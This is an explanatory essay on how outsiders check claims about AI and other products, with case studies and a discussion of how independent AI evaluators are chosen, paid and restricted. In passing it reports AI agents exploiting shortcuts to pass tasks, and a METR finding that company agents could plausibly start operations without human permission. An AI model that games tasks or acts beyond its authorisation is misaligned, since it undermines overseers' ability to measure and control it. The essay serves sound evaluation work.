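| Error | Anything that could cost a tenant money, a home or a legal right |
| Graders | One housing lawyer chosen by each side and a third chosen by the arbiter to break ties; none knows who wrote a question |
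| Predictions for the advice line's questions on the website | Company: 4–8% wrong; group: 20–30% wrong |
| Results that change a claim | Below 10%: the group stops using its figure. Above 18%: the company stops using its figure and adds a warning. Otherwise: both use the new figure |
| Arbiter | A statistician both sides accept, who keeps the data, settles disputes and can publish if one side leaves |
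| Afterwards | One follow-up test proposed by each side; a joint report by an agreed date, with 500 words of separate comment from each |

With 400 questions, a true rate of 6% would almost always produce a measured rate below 10%, and a true rate of 25% would almost always produce one above 18%. A side that is right therefore risks little by signing.

The separate question pools could also explain the dispute. Suppose the assistant gets 7% of the company's questions wrong, 24% of the group's and 13% of the advice line's. Each side's original figure would then have been about right for its own questions, but neither would have been a good estimate of how often the assistant gets tenants' usual questions wrong.

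The company could try the group's questions privately and then veto some that its assistant gets wrong. If the assistant gets 96 of the 400 wrong, vetoing 20 of those would lower its error rate from 24% to 20%. Publishing the results for the vetoed questions would expose this.

Agreeing on the interface beforehand would also avoid a quarrel like the one between Anthropic and IFPG over voting information. Anthropic and OpenAI made no such agreement for their 2025 cross-tests, since each company ran its own tests and neither was trying to settle a dispute.

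### Weak tests, unequal parties and absent ones

Both sides may prefer a test that can't embarrass them. If the company and the tenants' group used only 30 questions and found 4 errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 31%. Each side could then say the result was consistent with its original claim. Before anyone signs, the arbiter can prevent this by calculating how likely each side would be to give up its claim if the other were right.

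Honest compromise can also weaken a test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from another adversarial collaboration, notes that requiring a prediction from every theory can lead to tests of peripheral points. The company and the group might settle on simple questions about deposits because both sides' lawyers can grade them easily, and leave out evictions, where a mistake does the most harm.

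The company will usually have more staff, more money and control over access to the product. The group may accept poor terms because it fears losing that access or can't afford a long negotiation. Unequal standing can be a problem even between academics. One participant told Isch and colleagues that starting was stressful because the colleague who proposed the project was "roughly 10 times more accomplished". Deadlines and a statistician to advise the group would help. If the company refuses to take part, the group can publish its offer. A refusal is only weak evidence that the company expected to lose, but readers can at least see what the group was willing to risk.

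Two opponents can also share an interest that the public does not. The company and the tenants' group may both be satisfied with a test in English, although many tenants ask in other languages. In the statement published by Asterisk, the two teams agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is "generally good", but people whose jobs it threatens did not help write it. The arbiter could publish the draft agreement for comment and reserve some of the questions for people neither side represents.

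## Having outsiders repeat the test

Outsiders who can use a company's product can repeat the tests it has published, even if the company refuses to design a test with its critics. *Replication* means running a test again to see whether the result holds. People use the word for three different checks.

| Check | What outsiders do | What they need | What it can uncover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Regrade the saved answers and redo the sums | Every answer, the answer key, the grading program or instructions, and a list of dropped questions | Lenient grading, convenient exclusions, arithmetic mistakes |
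| Rerunning | Put the same questions to the same system again | The questions and grading rules, plus the exact version, prompts, tools, settings, number of attempts and spending limit | Luck, undisclosed tuning, a changed product |
| Retesting the claim | Write a new test of what the company said | A precise statement of the claim, and access to the product | A result that holds only for the original questions |

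Recomputing a score from existing runs usually takes fewer resources than other ways of repeating a test, and it can change the result a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. Counting every success gave roughly 13 hours. When reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both figures came from the same runs, but a reader given only one could not have worked out the other.

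Getting the same score on a rerun is weaker support for the original result than it may seem. If the questions had leaked into the model's training data, both scores will be inflated. New questions avoid this problem, but a different score on them is harder to interpret because they may be harder or easier than the originals.

### When the model has gone

Outsiders can't rerun a test if the company has withdrawn or changed the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need stable access, meaning continued use of the same model after newer versions replace it. Without it, outsiders can still recompute the score if someone saved the model's answers. Otherwise, they can only test the current version and report the result as a finding about that version.

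Including a downloadable model in the original test helps outsiders interpret a changed score, because anyone can keep an unchanged copy. Suppose the original test gave the company's model 70% and a downloadable model 60%. A year later, an outsider gets 63% for the company's current model and 60% for the downloadable one. The outsider's set-up probably didn't cause the fall. If both scores had dropped by 7 points, the set-up would be the first thing to check. When METR added tasks and moved to new software, it took a similar precaution by re-evaluating models under the new set-up.

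### Telling a failed replication from noise

Suppose a company reports 70% on 500 questions and an outsider gets 65%. If the outsider used 500 different questions of the same kind, the gap divided by its standard error is:

z = (0.70 − 0.65) ÷ √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.7

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. That is weak evidence that the replication failed, but not evidence that it succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the company's score could be accurate or about 11 points too high.

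Now suppose the outsider used the same 500 questions. The model lost 40 answers that it had got right the first time and gained 15 that it had got wrong. The other 445 results did not change, so only the 55 changes matter:

z = (40 − 15) ÷ √(40 + 15) ≈ 3.4

If the two runs differed only by luck, losses and gains would be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The same five-point gap is therefore much stronger evidence when both runs use the same questions, but outsiders can do this calculation only if the company publishes its result for each question.

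Even a z of 3.4 does not show what caused the difference. The company may have used better tools, or the model may have changed. If the company published the best of five runs, as in the building-regulations example, an honest rerun would also score about 1.8 points lower on average.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals. The software includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83%, but a 2021 study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan found 63%.

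The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. Rather than repeat Epic's test, the researchers tested the company's claim using a definition closer to that of federal health agencies, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

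Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the researchers' use of a "hypothetical configuration". Epic said they had set the alert threshold too low for most staff and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. The threshold cannot explain the AUC of 63%, because the AUC covers every threshold, but it does affect the number of alerts. At the Michigan setting, the model raised an alert for 18% of patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. Epic's complaint about tuning was stronger, and the study's results could not refute it.

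A later Michigan study needed only the scores the model had already produced for 77,000 patients. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 87% when the researchers included every prediction. The AUC fell to 62% when they included only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they included only those made before a clinician ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up on the tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, so the 87% gave little indication of whether it could warn a doctor in time.

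Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and three studies from 2026 tested it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned model at three hospitals around Boston.

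| Test of version 2 | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | Three sites | 83–86% |
| Wong and colleagues | Tuned to each of four health systems | 82–92% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Locally trained; three definitions of sepsis | 85–94% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Untuned; one peak score per patient | 86% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Untuned; repeated scores through the stay, each checked against the next eight hours | 62% |

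This time, researchers confirmed Epic's figures. They included Singh and Andrew Wong, who had both worked on the critical 2021 study and had some reason to hope for another failure, given their reputation for exposing Epic. The researchers also ran the first version on the same patients and got 65% to 84%, so the improvement is not just a difference between hospitals. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting as the source of Epic's figures, so the confirmation was hard to anticipate.

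The 62% shows how much the method still matters. A doctor sees alerts as they arrive, not one peak score per patient. At the threshold they used, Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted by patient, and about 24 when they counted by prediction.

Following the maker's instructions can also make a product look better than it is. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Excluding them is a reasonable way to measure how well the model works when it has the data it needs, but a hospital also has to treat those patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model, so the better results do not apply to them.

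### The wrong legal research tool

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. When they began selling AI research tools, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims with 202 questions registered in advance. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

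Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main research tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, instead tested its Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practical guides, not case law. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported complaints that it was unfair to compare this product with LexisNexis's general research tool. In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters explained that it had designed the product to decline questions outside its guides, and said it was confident that a study of the right tool would be positive.

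The complaint was fair, although the company had caused the problem by refusing requests for access. Thomson Reuters says it provided access after seeing a draft, in the days before publication, whereas the researchers say they got it after releasing their first results. The researchers then ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
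| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Thomson Reuters was right that Stanford should test Westlaw, but it was wrong about what the results would be. Westlaw was twice as accurate as the product Stanford had tested first, but it also hallucinated twice as often. It attempted more questions and wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 175, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

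Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests put the tool's accuracy at about 90%. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports that two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real-world questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Even if every incomplete answer were counted as correct, Stanford's figure would rise only from 42% to 67%. The other 23 points must come from easier questions, a more forgiving view of errors, or both. If Thomson Reuters released its questions and graded answers, outsiders could recompute the 90% under Stanford's definition.

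Thomson Reuters also said that tests should use realistic questions. Stanford's set included 22 questions that rested on a false premise, such as a mistaken belief about the law. But the tools did better on these than on ordinary research questions, so dropping them would have made the tools' results worse.

LexisNexis objected to the study's broad definition of hallucination and noted that it had released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, after the tests. But it also promoted the study's first results on a web page titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. Those results compared its tool with the Thomson Reuters product that was not designed for the task.

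LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August, so Stanford's figures are a poor guide to what lawyers can buy now. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three smaller companies' legal tools, but did not cover LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four scored within four points of one another and beat a group of lawyers on accuracy.

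The market leaders were missing from the published results of Vals's legal research test. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public. A vendor that can withhold its results can take independent tests privately and advertise only the good results. Thomson Reuters advertised an earlier Vals study in its *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* because its product CoCounsel had beaten other vendors at tasks such as summarising documents. Buyers could ask each vendor whether it has ever withdrawn from a test.

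### Google's chip-placement method

In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a method in *Nature* for arranging the large blocks of a computer chip. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. The main test used Google's own chips, whose designs were secret, so outsiders could not rerun it. Google released code in 2022.

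A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the missing parts of the code and tested the method on public designs. In 2023 the team reported that human experts, commercial software and simulated annealing generally did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help.

Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not followed the original method. The team had skipped pre-training, in which the program practised on other chips before starting on a new one. It had also used 26 processes to collect practice attempts, where Google had used 512, and 8 graphics processors, where Google had used 16. Google added that the team had stopped training too early and tested older kinds of chip.

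Any of these large differences could have made the results worse. But Google had also reported results without pre-training in its public instructions, because it could not share its pre-trained model. The San Diego study was therefore a reasonable test of what Google had released, though much weaker as a test of the work described in *Nature*.

People on both sides had stakes. Igor Markov, who wrote a detailed critique, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software that a successful rival method could displace. Satrajit Chatterjee, who had led a critical study inside Google, sued the company after it dismissed him in 2022. Google's researchers had their reputations to defend, and Mirhoseini and Goldie later founded a company that uses AI to design chips. Kahng's stake initially favoured Google, because he had written an admiring commentary for *Nature* when the paper came out. He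 later retracted the commentary.

*Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, publishing an addendum with more detail in September 2024. Google named the method AlphaChip and released a pre-trained model, which removed one obstacle to a fair rerun. A convincing rerun would use that model, train for as long as Google did, and give simulated annealing the same amount of computing, on public designs that neither side had used before. Publishing results from several stages of training would show whether the method was still improving when training stopped.

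### Agreeing on proper use beforehand

Epic, Thomson Reuters and Google all said that the outsiders had used their products wrongly, and each had a point. The objection is hard to judge when it comes after a bad result, because a company has no reason to raise it after a good one. A tester and a company could settle most of it in advance:

1. **Instructions.** The company states which product, version, settings, tuning and computing budget suit the claim. Ordinary customers must be able to follow the same instructions at a price they would pay.
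2. **A trial run.** The tester first tries to reproduce one of the company's published results. If that fails, the two sides look for the cause before the real test.
3. **A deadline.** The company can object to the set-up until the test starts. The report labels any later objection as late.
4. **Two set-ups.** The tester also runs the product as customers typically use it, and reports both scores.
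5. **Refusals.** The tester publishes every request for access and the company's answer.

The trial run would have been especially useful in the chip dispute. Failing to match Google's figures on a public design would have exposed the missing pre-training before anyone drew conclusions about the method. The second set-up matters most for products like Epic's, because if most hospitals never tune the model, a tuned model's score applies to few patients.

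Proper use sometimes depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI's playbook says that a test of the most a system can do should use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably build, while a comparison between systems should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. Its example is a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top budget, so the result was only a minimum for what the model could do. A replicator with less money could easily get a lower score even if the original result was correct.

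A developer's advice on proper use can also serve its interests. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, which is sensible because customers use Codex. But it also suggests Codex as a shared set-up for comparing different companies' models, which could favour its own. Running each model in each company's software would show how much the choice of software affects the results.

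### Who reruns developers' scores

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis regularly run public benchmarks on new models, METR estimates how long a task the models can complete, and Vals AI tests them on professional work. These groups can test most leading chatbots without special permission because anyone can buy access. They often use their own prompts and software, so many of their results come from new tests of a developer's claim rather than exact repeats of the developer's test.

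Nobody seems to keep a reliable count of how often outsiders' results match developers'. Individual mismatches attract attention, such as when Epoch AI reported 10% for o3 and OpenAI reported 25%, but they don't show how common such gaps are. EvalEval's database could provide a count if more of its entries recorded the full set-up.

The answer would also depend on how close two scores must be to count as agreement. Suppose a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the building-regulations example. Two runs of the same model on the same questions, with identical settings, would then differ by less than 1 point only about 36% of the time, but by less than 4 points about 94% of the time. If agreement required scores within 1 point, honest developers would therefore look unreliable.

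The direction of the gaps is more informative. If developers' scores were unbiased, about half would be higher than the outsider's and half lower. If they were higher in 30 of 40 independent comparisons, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, even if every individual gap was small enough to be noise. The excess could come from selective reporting or from developers knowing how to get the best results from their own models. Rerunning a sample of the tests with the developers' exact prompts and tools would help distinguish between these explanations.

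## Choosing, paying and protecting outside evaluators

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a publicly available model. To test an unreleased model, or to read a company's records of how its models behaved in training, an outsider needs the company's cooperation. The company usually picks the evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see and checks the report before publication. It may also pay for the work or hire the evaluator's staff afterwards. Each of these arrangements gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient.

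### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that changing such arrangements can help comes from factory audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

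Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the pollution again for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* and found that these safeguards had largely failed. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

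Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new scheme for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
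4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the new terms, not just from choosing more honest auditors.

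Because the experiment introduced all four parts together, it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take the money without measuring anything, unless somebody checks. Checks alone would be weak if plants could still reward lenient auditors with repeat business. Together, the parts are hard to evade. If the colleges had a 20% chance of repeating any given reading, an auditor who invented ten readings would face an 89% chance that they repeated at least one (1 − 0.8^10).

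AI differs from factory pollution in two ways that make the scheme harder to copy. The first is measurement. A college can test the same chimney ten days later and compare its reading with the auditor's. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so the people running a central pool couldn't tell which evaluator's estimate of that risk deserved the bonus. They could still check narrower claims, such as a benchmark score or a count of incidents. The second difference is legal. A Gujarat plant that submitted no audit risked closure, whereas AI companies mostly let evaluators in voluntarily and can turn away one they dislike.

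### A standard for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and fill in a checklist. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to the standard, so METR now reports on its own compliance with rules it helped to write.

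In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its own staff's. Besides the limits on ownership and payment described earlier, the signatories asked companies to:

- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements
- give them the access of a highly privileged employee and a direct line to the board
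- restrict redactions to a few purposes, such as protecting trade secrets, privacy and security
- protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.

The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but also the heads of Transluce, Vals AI, Artificial Analysis and AVERI, who signed in a personal capacity. Organisations like theirs would gain work or influence if companies followed the letter. However, several of the conditions also restrict evaluators, including the ban on other significant business with the companies they assess.

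Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. The checklist question about current employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and discussions about future jobs like those described earlier. One of his examples is a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and was then credited on a METR report covering OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

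The rule against control has a similar gap, because it covers only the company under test. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. American heart-medicine guidelines are stricter. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

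Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't stop the hope of future access from influencing current work. A redraft could fix the problems with jobs, competitors and donors' holdings, but disclosing the hope of future access doesn't reduce its influence. Every evaluator who wants to return has the same incentive, and only guaranteeing access, or having someone else assign the evaluators, would remove it.

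People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticised in his second. He also expected to hear that donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold theirs. He thinks such replies miss the point, because the public judges independence by all the funding and job ties together. That is a fair objection to the word "independent", but it does not show that any particular finding is wrong. Contracts may also address some of these concerns. For example, OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

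### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the best-documented example of such an arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

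Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when staff could start using them, which outsiders rarely learn. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Its estimates therefore depended on Anthropic's measurements.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark evidence was just as loose:

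| Analysis of benchmark scores | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The benchmarks are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also used other evidence to settle on a factor of about two, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

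The job discussions described earlier matter more in a team this small, because one person could have done a large share of the work. They may not have affected the result, and it isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred, since a high estimate could attract investors but also alarm regulators. METR's critical review of the August risk report suggests that METR did not simply defer to the company. Still, an evaluator can avoid this doubt by removing anyone who starts such discussions from the assessment.

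Many people will have seen the result only in a news summary. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to "an independent monitoring group". That sentence omits that the result was limited to well-specified tasks and that the group depended on Anthropic for its evidence.

Anthropic could make the estimate easier to trust without publishing its secrets. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read a random fifth of the removed evidence and report whether it supported METR's interpretation. This would be the closest equivalent to the repeat readings in Gujarat. It would work best if someone other than Anthropic or METR picked the second evaluator.

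### What METR gave up for cooperation

METR had already acknowledged that depending on companies affects its work. In early 2026 it examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them very hard to shut down.

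The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. However, until a company had approved the release of its own information, it could leave the project silently. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

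METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced these terms and some smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stood by its conclusions.

Leaving out a weak claim is good practice if the evaluator holds flattering claims to the same standard. Requiring stronger proof for bad news would bias a report even if every sentence in it were true. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure is harder to defend. Readers can see that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth took part and left after seeing something it disliked. Publishing a list of participants before the work began would have solved this, though some companies might then have refused to join.

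### Who decides what gets published

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who may have had their own reasons for disclosing them.

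The companies said they were concerned that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to competitors. One safeguard under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Both would reduce leaks, but employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who can work for only one company at a time will find it harder to refuse bad terms.

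Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters report, gave a second reason for withholding information, which is that some of it could help people misuse AI. Both reasons are legitimate. But as another of Reuters' sources noted, what a company regards as a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. A training method that makes a model much more capable is one example.

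The terms seem to have changed quickly. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, describes editorial restrictions that lasted until October. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report under older terms, which Jurkovic and colleagues expected to change for later work. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could only make redactions.

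OpenAI's first embedded assessments show what terms a company may now accept. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project due to start in early December 2026. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None; free tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
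| Access | Records and interviews; no direct use of unreleased models | Direct use of a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests and transcripts |
| Requests for more | Anthropic could refuse | OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of trade secrets and other non-public information |
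| Disclosing redactions | Allowed, including whether findings depended on them | Allowed if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Internal-only models | Could discuss, subject to redaction | No published results |

The last row lists the most serious restriction on Transluce, because the public has no other way to learn about models that OpenAI never releases. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, which could lead to changes inside the company but won't inform anyone outside it. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The screening is reasonable, but a company could use it to keep out a severe critic. Publishing the number of people it rejects, with the general reason for each, would discourage that.

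Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months under slightly different terms, which are quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents a careless remark from being published as a finding. It also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish a worried employee's warning when Apollo has no other way to confirm it, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

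Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. A checklist about current employment would miss the conflicts of interest created by Anthropic's investment and OpenAI's reported interest in buying the company.

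NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a risk estimate was too low, since publishing that early would not help an attacker. A contract could allow delay only for such security holes and set a date after which the evaluator may publish anyway.

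### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but doesn't oblige them to hire an outsider. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice accompanying the Act must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. The company still chooses the evaluator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

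American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that none were. The law also protects developers' employees who assess such risks from retaliation, but it doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

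Anthropic notes that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves the companies free to negotiate who those evaluators are and what they may publish.

### Proposals for changing who chooses and pays

Several proposals would reduce the companies' control, but they tackle different parts of the problem.

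| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers: the state approves private evaluators and can withdraw a licence | Unqualified or dishonest evaluators | Companies can still hire the most lenient |
| Central clearinghouse: one body collects fees and assigns evaluators | Companies choosing and paying their own evaluator | Whoever runs the body can favour one side |
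| Insurers: an insurer assesses the risk and pays if harm occurs | Lenient assessments that cost the evaluator nothing | Harms too large or unusual to insure |
| Public evaluators: government staff do the tests | Dependence on companies' money | Political pressure |
| Assurance levels: standard grades for how thorough an assessment was | Readers mistaking a shallow check for a deep one | Choice and payment |

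In Gujarat, certified auditors still filed false reports when plants chose and paid them, which suggests that licensing is not enough on its own. Of the proposals, a clearinghouse is the most similar to the scheme that worked. Under the insurance proposal, an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a reason to assess risks accurately. But an insurer that covers only the first $100 million of a $10 billion disaster pays 1% of the cost, so it has little reason to investigate the worst outcomes thoroughly.

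Public evaluators are free of commercial pressure but can still face political pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An office like that could push for softer or harder tests to suit government policy. A fixed budget and a legal duty to publish would make that more difficult.

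The people making these proposals often have something to gain. The non-profit Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers, and its chief executive signed the September letter. Rajiv Dattani also signed it. He co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain customers if companies had to insure against AI risks. According to Bak-Coleman, he also sits on METR's board. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes levels running from a short audit to continuous checks designed to catch a company's deception. Its lead author heads AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies and would gain influence if such audits became standard.

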